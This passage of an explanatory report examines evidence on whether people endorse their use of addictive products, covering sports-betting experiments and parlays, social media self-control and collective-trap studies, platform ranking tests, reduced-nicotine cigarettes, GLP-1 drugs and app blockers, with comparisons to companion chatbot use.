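The bonus works like a lump sum, averaging $27.75, combined with a charge of 2 cents on every dollar bet. For someone who doesn't want to bet less, the charge is only a cost, which the economists put at $12.03 on average, so the bonus should be worth $15.72. Participants valued it at $17.58. The extra $1.86, a 12% premium, is what they would pay for the incentive to bet less. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274, so they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents per dollar of reduction.

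The participants also predicted how much they would bet. Naive bettors should bet more than they predict, but the participants bet slightly less than they predicted, so the experiment found no evidence of naivety. However, before making their predictions, they were shown how much they had bet in the past month, which probably made the predictions more accurate.

The experiment separates two kinds of harm. Weak self-control can lead a bettor to bet more than he planned, even when he knows exactly what betting costs. A bettor who keeps to his plan can still be harmed by false beliefs about the odds of winning his money back, because he may lose money he would not have risked had he known them. In this sample, false beliefs distorted the value of a bet about ten times as much as weak self-control did.

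The second bettor complicates the idea of an endorsed preference. He approves of his betting in the morning as well as at night because he holds the same mistaken belief at both times. A companion user could similarly plan to talk to a chatbot every evening because she wrongly believes it will make her less lonely. Time to reflect would not help her unless she also learned how the chatbot was affecting her.

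Most of the 444 participants endorsed betting itself. When asked why they bet, 81% said it made watching sports more fun, and only 2% said they couldn't stop but wished they could bet less. One in five thought they bet too much. Brown and colleagues also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to give up betting on their linked apps for 30 days. On average, participants asked for more than the estimated cost of their overoptimism, which suggests that a ban would leave the average participant worse off.

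A tax could reduce betting that people would not choose if they knew its cost, while leaving the rest. The economists estimated that the best single rate would be 4.97 cents per dollar wagered, more than twice the 2023 average of about 2 cents, and that it would cut betting by around 30%. This rate is lower than the average participant's combined bias because the heaviest bettors, whose bets count for more in the calculation, had more accurate beliefs. Because a single rate is too high for some people and too low for others, it would achieve only half the benefit of a hypothetical tax matched to each person's bias.

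The estimate leaves out harm to families, the way habits grow, and severe gambling problems, which the sample was too small to study. Including these would raise the best tax. If sportsbooks already charge much more than their costs, the best tax would be lower.

### The rise of parlays

A parlay is a single bet that pays out only if several things all happen. For example, a bettor might need one team to win, the total score to pass 45 and a particular player to make three mistakes. Sportsbooks kept an average of 9% of the money wagered in the United States in 2023, a share known as the hold rate. The reported rate for parlays is 20% to 30%, although Brown and colleagues describe this range as anecdotal.

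A parlay can cost so much more because the sportsbook's cut compounds. Suppose a sportsbook keeps 5 cents per dollar on an ordinary bet, so the bettor gets back 95 cents on average. If it combines four unrelated bets like this and multiplies their odds, the average return is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 cents. The hold rate rises from 5% to 19%, which isn't obvious from the advertised payout.

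In Illinois, Colorado and New Jersey, the states that reported separate figures for parlays, these bets supplied 60% to 75% of sportsbook revenue in 2024 from only 25% to 35% of the money wagered, according to Stanford IFDM. If the overall hold rate in those states was also 9%, the midpoints of these ranges imply that sportsbooks kept about 20% of the money bet on parlays and 4% of the rest. The parlay figure is at the lower end of the anecdotal range.

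Parlay bettors were also the most mistaken about their prospects. In the experiment, people who placed a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who placed little on them, because they lost far more but predicted nearly the same returns. Parlays may mislead people because combining several probabilities is hard, or they may attract people who are already overoptimistic. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. If parlays cause the whole difference, the economists estimate that the best tax on them is more than three times the best tax on other bets.

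Parlays became this important while sportsbooks were competing hard for customers. The Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting in 2018, and by 2024 sportsbooks were spending $1.2 billion a year on advertising. The result resembles the markets in which firms compete on the prices buyers notice and profit from the costs they overlook. For example, DraftKings, one of the largest sportsbooks, planned to add a visible fee to cover New York's high tax but dropped the idea when users objected. Parlays cost users much more than the fee would have, but that cost is hidden in the odds.

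That doesn't prove competition caused the change. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel handle more than 70% of American sports-betting transactions, and a monopolist would also want to sell a product with such a high margin. Some people may simply enjoy a small chance of a large win, even at a poor price.

### Why information and voluntary limits did little

Some sportsbooks show customers their past results, which should correct false beliefs, and most let customers set limits, which should help with self-control. Brown and colleagues tested both tools.

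The researchers showed a random half of participants how much they had really won or lost per $100 that year. This didn't make them less optimistic on average, because they hadn't been underestimating their losses and, if anything, remembered doing slightly worse than they had. They still expected to do better in the future, perhaps because they put their losses down to bad luck and their wins down to skill. A companion app that reported Nina's hours each week would have the same problem if she already knew the total and expected next month to be better.

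The economists also required a random half to choose a weekly betting limit at each sportsbook, although anyone who didn't want one could enter a figure like $9,999,999. The limits people chose would have reduced betting by about 3%. Eliminating self-control problems would have reduced it by 7.7%, according to the economists' model. People without self-control problems almost never chose a limit that would restrict them, so the restrictive limits mostly applied to people who had such problems. But many others who wanted to bet less didn't choose a restrictive limit, apparently because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

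Stanford IFDM, writing about the same experiment in April 2026, calls current tools of both kinds largely ineffective. That is accurate for the information about past results but a little too harsh a judgment of limits, which helped some of the people who needed them. But few people use limits without being prompted. DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that fewer than 5% of its users in the state used them.

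British customers used limits more often, but many of the limits were too high to have much effect. Forrest and McHale found that customers had used the deposit-limit tool on 21.5% of the accounts studied. In more than a third of these cases, the limit was equivalent to over £50,000 a month, and some limits were in the millions. Holders of only 0.9% of the accounts set up or changed pop-up reminders of how long they had been playing.

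Self-exclusion is a much stronger commitment device, because it closes the account for a period that the customer chooses. Holders of 2.3% of accounts, or about 235,000, did this during the year, and half of them chose five years or more. Their average loss was £931, around three times the average for all accounts, even though they had stopped partway through the year. These customers had clearly come to want less gambling than the company would sell them, but many had lost a good deal before they acted.

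Someone who self-excludes from one company can also still bet with its competitors. Volberg recommends merging Connecticut's three separate exclusion lists and making customers set limits before they play. Germany goes further, limiting online sports-betting deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed companies.

Companies can also intervene. After British operators telephoned customers they were worried about, those customers' losses fell sharply over the next month. Forrest and McHale warn that much of the fall might have happened anyway, because operators called people after unusually heavy gambling, and people tend to gamble less after such periods.

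The largest British operators later began turning away some of their most profitable customers. The regulator had toughened its enforcement policy in 2017 and imposed £188 million in penalties by March 2023, often because companies had failed to check on people who were losing large amounts. The government was also preparing stricter rules. Forrest and McHale think these pressures explain the change. By early 2023, the operators had more active accounts and were taking more bets, but their yield had fallen by about 16%.

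## Do people want the social media they use?

Most social media is free, so researchers can't add up the money its users have lost, as they can with betting accounts. Users spend time instead, and many say they spend too much, but complaining is easy and may not reflect what they would choose. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms, but one plaintiff's case doesn't establish how common the problem is or what other users would prefer. Economists have tried to measure users' preferences by offering them money and tools to change their use.

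### Paying people to cut down, and letting them limit themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint of the subject. Each installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The paper counts Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media, which is a loose definition because people use browsers for many other things. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six, nearly half of their total screen time.

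A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced this use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the others, so they must have valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit formation.

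The payments were also a test of Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Participants learned about the money three weeks before they could start earning it. A rational addict would begin cutting down immediately, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The participants understood how habits work and predicted roughly how long the effect would last. Yet they barely cut down in advance. Their reduction was about 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who act fully on that knowledge.

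To measure self-control problems, the economists gave a separately chosen 60% of participants a way to set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it ahead of time, as Nina does when she makes her plans in the morning. When time ran out, some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all.

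Setting a limit was optional, and participants earned nothing for doing it. Even so, 89% of those with the feature set a limit low enough to restrict their normal use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks of the experiment. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. After trying the feature for three weeks, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three.

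This is a much stronger response than Brown and colleagues got from sports bettors, perhaps because people can predict their time on Facebook more easily than their betting. The social media participants also had more help, since the survey asked how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match. The economists expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Only 5% of the people they first surveyed were already using an app to limit their phone use.

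Participants also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the economists had just told them how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. The economists estimated that participants foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation they would face.

### How 22 minutes becomes a third of all use

Allcott and colleagues' best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They estimated this with a model that combines the results of the two treatments. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. They assumed that this reduction was the entire direct effect of poor self-control, which is cautious because many people could extend their limits.

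They then added the effect of habit. In their model, an extra minute a day for three weeks leads to another 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks, 0.10 over the three after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes also strengthen the habit, so the long-run effect is 24 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

If the model is right, the limits should have reduced use by more over time as people's habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore more certain than the 31%, which is a projection. That projection could still be too low, since most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave higher estimates.

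People also vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

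People who cut down felt only a little better. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which the economists put at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or group training. Most of the gain came from better concentration. The limits raised overall well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. But participants had reduced their use for six weeks at most.

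The results also come from volunteers at the start of the pandemic, when people were spending more time on their phones. Participants described similar feelings about their phone use in 2019, so the pandemic probably didn't cause the problem. The sample was younger, better educated and more female than the country as a whole, and adjusting for this makes the estimated self-control problem larger. The experiment included nobody under 18 and took place before short videos had spread across most platforms.

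### Why people can overuse something that benefits them

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who uses a product too much can still get a large surplus, because the hours she wants to spend on it may benefit her far more than the extra hours harm her.

Allcott and colleagues estimated the cost of overuse from how people responded to the payments. In the moment, temptation makes an hour of social media seem worth $1.09 more than the same person would have judged it to be in advance. The loss on the 24 excess minutes a day rises from almost nothing for the first minute to the full $1.09 an hour for the last, so it averages about 55 cents an hour. That comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits.

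Across 254 million American users, the loss from overuse comes to about $20.3 billion a year. But the economists cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. On these figures, people would lose much more if a large platform disappeared than they now lose by overusing all of them. However, the loss estimate is rough and leaves out any harms or benefits of heavy use that may build up over the years.

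Nina's case could be similar. If her planned half hour is the best part of her day and the next hour and a half is slightly worse than sleeping, she overuses the chatbot but is still better off with it. A tool that helped her stop at half past eleven would then be better for her than a ban.

### Product market traps

Standard estimates of consumer surplus take everyone else's use as given, or assume that other people's use of a platform doesn't harm those who stay off it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without these assumptions. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September.

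Students who used one of these platforms first stated how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. If the researchers selected a student, a computer would make her a random offer, and she would receive that amount if it was at least what she had asked for. Asking for more than she needed could only make her miss an offer she would have liked to accept.

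She then answered the same question assuming that the researchers had also offered money to every other participating student at her university. Finally, she chose for the whole group whether all of them, including her, would deactivate for four weeks or carry on. This time she could show that she would give up money to have everyone leave.

| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
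|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| She leaves after the researchers offer the others money to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In the first situation, 92% of TikTok users wanted to be paid to leave, but in the last, 60% preferred that everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, where people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist.

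To see how the trap works, suppose the average TikTok user values a campus without TikTok at $0. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24 to her, and quitting alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79. She would prefer that nobody used TikTok, but she can't make everyone else quit, so she keeps using it. Students who didn't use TikTok said they would pay an average of $65 to have the others quit, which suggests that being left out makes students worse off.

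This can happen to someone with perfect self-control. A student may decide in the morning how long to use TikTok that night, stick to her plan, and be right to do so given what her classmates are doing. A time limit wouldn't solve her problem. Even an agreement to leave might not last. The $39 in the table suggests that students still value TikTok when many of their classmates may be giving it up, so each of them would be tempted to go back.

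To check whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps such as Google Maps. Students also valued these apps somewhat less when everyone had to give them up together, so part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram may come from the question itself. But they still valued the map apps highly, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

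The answers are not fully consistent. Among users, 33% would prefer a world without TikTok and 57% a world without Instagram, yet TikTok users were willing to pay more than Instagram users for a temporary shutdown. The average Instagram user would have paid for a shutdown, but the median user would have needed to receive about $10 to accept one. The samples were also far from representative, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who refused probably like the platforms more, but 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

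No group shutdown took place. The researchers had said they would run one only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they fell far short. Participants thought a shutdown had about a 45% chance, so most probably took the question seriously. Those who thought it more likely didn't like the platforms any more than the others did.

Users who wished a platform didn't exist but stayed on it most often said they were afraid of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can exploit this fear by making it worse not to use its product, instead of making the product better. For example, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account.

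Companion apps probably create weaker traps than social media does. A student who wants to leave TikTok has to think about what her classmates will do. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so someone who never opens Replika doesn't miss much that her friends are discussing, and a user can delete it without losing touch with anyone she knows. A slower version of the problem could still develop if people who spend their evenings with chatbots have less time for their friends, who then turn to chatbots too.

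### What platforms found when they tried to satisfy users

Some of the best evidence that companies gain by treating users well comes from a Facebook test of notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog by the company's data scientists, described how some users received only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, but the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end of the year these users were using Facebook more than before.

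Instagram has had similar results. Meta (2022) reported that choosing the notifications most likely to change what a user did let it send far fewer without reducing engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a newer system, which sends fewer but more varied notifications, raised engagement rates. These are the company's own accounts, and it has little reason to publish a test showing that annoying people was profitable. In all of these cases, Meta also aims to increase use, or at least protect it. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that the software predicts both how likely you are to want a notification and how likely you are to open the app after getting it.

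*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence of this kind from across the industry. It draws on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and compares what they said with published research and leaked documents. Most platforms decide what to show by predicting what each user will click, watch or comment on. The participants discussed what happens when platforms also use other signals, such as the quality of a post or what users say about it in surveys.

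In two experiments, the short-term and long-term effects on use were opposite. YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. A month later, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall.

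Habit formation alone can't explain these reversals. The Facebook users who saw more clickbait were more active at first, so they should have developed the stronger habit and stayed more active. Instead, they became less active than the other users, which suggests that low-quality content drove people away more than habit kept them coming back. The notification test supports the same conclusion, because the users who received more alerts also lost their early lead in activity.

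Facebook's 2018 change to its feed is weaker evidence. The company began prioritizing posts it expected to lead to "meaningful social interactions". In one test, this increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But several other measures of satisfaction barely moved, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new feed and those who had gone six months without it.

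Surveys about individual posts or videos are more useful than surveys about the whole platform. YouTube asks a sample of viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It then uses the predictions to help choose what to recommend. People who rate things out of five nearly always answer four or five, so one YouTube survey offered several degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

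Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, though not every survey model did. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this link. The models' predictions of survey answers are also crude. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which would account for only 4% of the variation in answers.

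There is also much evidence that content people dislike can hold their attention. Mark Zuckerberg, who told Patel in 2025 that users usually know what is valuable to them, wrote in 2018 that the closer posts get to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with them, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality. A study of political posts on Facebook and Twitter found that people shared posts about the opposing side roughly twice as often as posts about their own.

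Unlike the clickbait on Facebook, ranking posts by predicted engagement increases use for a long time. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A company that stopped ranking posts by predicted engagement altogether would therefore probably lose a lot of use, even in the long run.

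But these experiments don't show that people preferred worse content. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources, because the normal feed also used quality signals. Users may have spent more time on the normal feed because it was more compelling, better, or both.

### When retention stands in for endorsement

Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform, such as how many people open it each day. This is closer to an endorsed preference than minutes spent, because people may stay on an app without deciding to. Long-run retention is most informative when people can leave without losing much and understand how the product affects them. Someone tired of tabloid videos can easily spend the evening on something other than YouTube, so her return suggests that she likes what she finds there.

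Retention is much weaker evidence of what people want when they stay on a platform because others do. TikTok could keep every student in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment while most of them wished they could all leave together.

Counting daily users also misses most overuse. Without self-control problems, the average participant in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would have spent about 105 minutes a day on social media instead of 153. She would have opened the apps every day either way, so the number of daily users would be the same. A company that tracks this number has a reason to remove whatever drives people away, but little reason to help those who stay use its product less.

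Even a company that wants to keep its users for years may not track them for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks and judge their teams over 6 to 12 months. When Facebook removed quality rules, the change still looked like a success after a month. A start-up that pays for the computing behind every conversation may run out of money before it learns that users are growing tired of its product.

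The attachment that Muldoon and Parke describe makes retention even harder to interpret for companion apps. A Replika user who has decided the relationship is bad for her may put off leaving for years, and until she leaves, she will appear in the company's figures as one of its most loyal customers.

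## Do less addictive products and tools for self-restraint sell?

In July 1989, Philip Morris began selling Next, a cigarette with nearly all the nicotine removed, in Omaha, Hartford and Toledo. Nicotine makes smoking hard to give up, so smokers who wanted to smoke less could now buy a less addictive cigarette. Next won only about 0.2% of the market, according to GSTHR's *Dead ends*, a history of attempts to make safer cigarettes. Philip Morris withdrew it that year and tried again in 1990 in Tampa, where it also sold poorly. Estimates of the project's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to $300 million.

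### Why Next failed

The simplest explanation, which Schwartz (1999) gives in *Reengineering the Cigarette*, is that people in the test markets wanted their nicotine. They may also have disliked the taste. Philip Morris said Next tasted the same as a regular cigarette, according to PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes*, but nicotine is bitter and makes smoke harsher, so removing it can change the taste as well as the effect on the brain. A smoker who thought something was missing could have meant the taste or the effect of the nicotine.

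Critics pointed out that Next had more tar than many other cigarettes, and predicted that heavy smokers would smoke more to get the nicotine they craved. Their worry about health was reasonable, but the tar is a poor explanation for the low sales. Lynn Kozlowski, a professor at Pennsylvania State University who surveyed smokers, told Schwartz that most of them didn't know how much tar their brand delivered.

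Opposition from health groups doesn't explain much of Next's failure either. The American Cancer Society and two other charities asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate Next as a drug, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Coalition Seeks FDA Regulation of Two Tobacco Products* (1991) dates their petition to April 1991. By then Next had failed in four cities. Earlier criticism may have put off some buyers, and no respected health body endorsed it.

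VLN, a newer cigarette from 22nd Century Group with 95% less nicotine than usual, helps test these explanations, including price. The FDA authorised it in December 2021 and allows the company to advertise that it "helps you smoke less". The company has run price promotions, and more than 2,000 stores carry the Pinnacle version of VLN. Yet VLN brought in only about $26,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to 22nd Century Group's *Advances VLN® Commercialization Through Expanded Retail Support and Brand-Building Initiatives* (2026). That figure is net of discounts and expected returns, so it understates what shoppers spent. Stores may also have had old stock to clear. Tobacco Reporter's *22nd Century Reports Momentum for VLN Products* says the company sent out about 8,800 cartons in the last quarter of 2025, roughly five for each new outlet. But revenue was no higher in the third quarter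 of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *22nd Century Group Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with investors. On that call, managers cited a study in which over 70% of more than 1,000 smokers were interested in cutting their nicotine while still smoking.

VLN is an imperfect test of demand for less addictive cigarettes, because a firm with $6 million in cash can't advertise as Philip Morris could, and many smokers have probably never heard of the product. But Next also sold poorly despite its rich owner, and VLN has sold poorly despite having the official approval that Next lacked. The most likely common cause is the missing nicotine, along with any effect its absence has on the taste.

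Such a cigarette can still help the people who smoke it. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, Donny and colleagues (2015) gave smokers free cigarettes for six weeks. By the end, those whose cigarettes had the least nicotine were smoking about 15 a day, compared with 21 for those whose cigarettes had a normal amount. The critics of Next may therefore have been wrong to expect people to smoke more. But the better such a cigarette works, the fewer packs each customer buys, which is awkward for the company selling it.

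### Products that kept the nicotine

Smokers have switched to products that promised less harm but kept the nicotine. Filter cigarettes rose from less than 1% of the American market in 1950 to 87% in 1975, as the public grew worried about lung cancer. PBS quotes a 1976 memo by Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who wrote that most people who smoked filter cigarettes had switched to reduce their risk but were getting as much nicotine and tar as before, or more.

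The same thing happened with "light" cigarettes, which made up nearly two-thirds of American sales by 1999. Many had tiny holes near the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers made up for this by inhaling more deeply, puffing more often and sometimes covering the holes without noticing. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, cites earlier research in which smokers of low-yield brands took in about as much nicotine, tar and carbon monoxide as other smokers. In a survey described by the Wall Street Journal reporter Alix Freedman, 56% of low-tar smokers wrongly used advertised tar figures to judge which brands were safer.

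According to the National Cancer Institute (2001), these products had a ready market because nicotine made quitting hard and advertising had convinced smokers that switching was a real step towards health. In *The dark side of marketing seemingly “Light” cigarettes*, Pollay and Dewhirst found from internal documents that companies feared low-yield cigarettes might wean people off smoking. The smokers who switched had thought about their health and acted on it, but they had bad information, like the sports bettors who approved of their betting because they were wrong about the odds.

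E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches change the product more substantially by removing the smoke. William Farone, a former research director at Philip Morris, had argued for something similar in 1999. He thought the company was wrong to leave the nicotine out of Next, and should have removed everything harmful and then put the nicotine back. A pouch is a small bag of nicotine and flavouring that the user tucks under the lip. Americans bought 581.4 million cans of the leading brand, Zyn, in 2024, which brought its owner $1.88 billion, according to MedShadow. Zyn therefore brought in as much every seven or eight minutes as VLN did in three months. Philip Morris International reported shipping 205 million cans in the US in the third quarter of 2025, 37% more than a year earlier.

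Philip Morris International still made most of its revenue from cigarettes in that quarter, however. Smoke-free products supplied 41%, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025). In July 2026, the company reported growing cigarette sales in Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt despite raising prices by about 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Philip Morris to lift Zyn investment, cigarette demand drives earnings beat* (2026).

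A smoker who switches completely to nicotine pouches probably gains a large health benefit. Pouches don't burn and lack many of the carcinogens in traditional tobacco products, though nobody has decades of evidence on them yet. Someone who has never smoked gets no such benefit and may acquire a habit. E-cigarettes can help smokers quit without ending their nicotine use. In *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, Hajek and colleagues (2019) followed 886 people trying to quit smoking with help from British stop-smoking services. After a year, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of those given products such as patches and gum. Among the successful quitters, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still using e-cigarettes, while 9% of the other group were still using their patches or gum.

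Keeping the nicotine doesn't guarantee sales. In October 1988, R.J. Reynolds began testing Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it and greatly reduced the cancer-causing compounds that smokers inhaled. Time reported that it tasted and smelled awful to most consumers. Reynolds estimated that people would need two or three packs to get used to it, but most smoked one cigarette and shared the rest with friends. Reynolds said smokers were very interested in the concept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smokeless Cigarette Snuffed Out*, but dropped Premier within a year. Philip Morris also withdrew cigarettes with high-tech filters after weak results in test markets, according to CStore Decisions' *Philip Morris USA Pulls High Tech Filter Cigarettes* (2008). The company hadn't claimed that they reduced health risks, so smokers had little reason to put up with a different taste.

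| Product | What the maker removed | Normal nicotine? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and "light" cigarettes | Less tar than buyers believed | Yes | Took over most of the US market |
| Premier | Most of the smoke | Yes | Failed within a year |
| Zyn | All of the smoke | Yes | 581 million US cans in 2024 |
| Next | Nearly all the nicotine | No | About 0.2% of the market |
| VLN | 95% of the nicotine | No | About $26,000 in a quarter |

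These cases fit the hypothesis that buyers reward the removal of a harm they can see more readily than the removal of what keeps them buying. Filters suggest that the harm only has to seem to be removed. But nicotine is also much of what smokers enjoy, so taking it out of Next made the cigarette less enjoyable as well as less addictive. Next's failure therefore doesn't show that people would reject a product that was just as enjoyable but not addictive.

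Manufacturers' reluctance to sell safer cigarettes also explains part of the apparently weak demand for them. In 1958, a Philip Morris scientist proposed that the firm admit the dangers of smoking and attack competitors that had no safer cigarette, as Transparent does to Hilton in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example. Lawyers feared that this would invite lawsuits over ordinary cigarettes. In the 1970s, Liggett developed an additive that almost eliminated tumours when researchers painted smoke residue on the skin of mice. Liggett never sold a cigarette containing the additive, and a former industry lawyer said that other manufacturers had pressed it to give up the project.

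### What smokers' regret shows

Smokers may not buy less addictive cigarettes, but most of them wish they had never started. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong, Hammond and colleagues, 2004) surveyed more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had their lives over again. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American smokers wanted to quit in 2022 and just over half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded.

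This makes it hard to treat cigarette sales as a measure of how much smokers value smoking. But it doesn't show how badly they choose, because even Becker and Murphy's rational addict might regret starting once she learned how addictive nicotine is. Agreeing with a survey statement also takes no effort, and smokers know what answer people expect. The failed attempts to quit are better evidence because they do take effort, though Becker and Murphy would call them experiments.

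Regret doesn't create a market for Next either. Someone who wishes she didn't smoke wants to be a non-smoker, and switching to a cigarette that she enjoys less and that can still give her cancer doesn't make her one. Similarly, if most users of a companion app said they regretted starting, they wouldn't necessarily buy a duller one. They might want to spend their evenings doing something else.

### Alcohol-free beer and appetite-reducing drugs

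Alcohol-free beer has sold much better than nicotine-free cigarettes. The drinks research firm IWSR reported that its worldwide sales grew by about 9% by volume in 2024, while sales of beer as a whole fell slightly. It still makes up only around 2% of all beer. People buy beer for its taste and for the company they drink it in, and removing the alcohol leaves most of this intact. Most American buyers of alcohol-free drinks also buy alcohol, so many probably want something to drink on a weeknight or before driving home rather than a way to give up alcohol.

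A less addictive companion could resemble either product. If users stay up late because the app pleads with them when they say goodbye, its makers could remove the pleading and keep the conversation, as a brewer removes alcohol from beer. If users stay up because the companion is warm and endlessly interested in them, removing those qualities would leave a product like Next.

The strongest recent demand for self-restraint tools is for drugs that reduce appetite. GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding et al., 2021) found that people who took semaglutide lost 14.9% of their body weight over 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 12.4% of American adults said they had taken a GLP-1 injection to lose weight, up from 5.8% early in 2024.

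The main weakness of a lock is that it leaves Nina's urge at night as strong as ever. These drugs avoid that problem, because someone who injects semaglutide on Sunday has a weaker urge to eat on Thursday. She makes one decision a week, at a time she chooses, and can't undo it when she opens the fridge. The drugs also show that tools for self-restraint can come from companies that don't sell the temptation, since snack makers had no reason to invent them.

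Sales of GLP-1 drugs still overstate the demand for self-control itself. People take them to improve their health and appearance, and would presumably be just as happy with a pill that had the same benefits but let them eat whatever they liked. *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) examined the records of 125,474 American patients and found that 64.8% of those without type 2 diabetes had stopped within a year. Many probably stopped because of high prices and side effects, so this figure doesn't show that patients no longer wanted to eat less.

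### App blockers and simple phones

A program called one sec makes people pause for a breath when they open a distracting app, then asks if they still want to continue. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. They gave up 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen for one sec to interrupt. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first.

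One of the three researchers, Frederik Riedel, created the app. The participants had already chosen to install it, so the results don't show how it would affect an average phone owner. But they suggest that a few seconds' delay can help people who want help, even though anyone can wait it out. Such people are difficult to find, and as in the experiment on phone limits, good results among users don't imply a large market.

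Simple phones, which make calls and send texts but have few or no apps, are a stricter solution. They get a lot of press coverage but few buyers. Counterpoint Research estimated that basic phones made up only about 2% of American handset sales in 2023, and that includes phones bought because they were cheap or easy to use. Giving up a smartphone's maps, camera, bank card and train tickets to avoid one app is a big sacrifice, and buyers do without them even on days when they wouldn't have opened the app.

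### Signing up to be held to a plan

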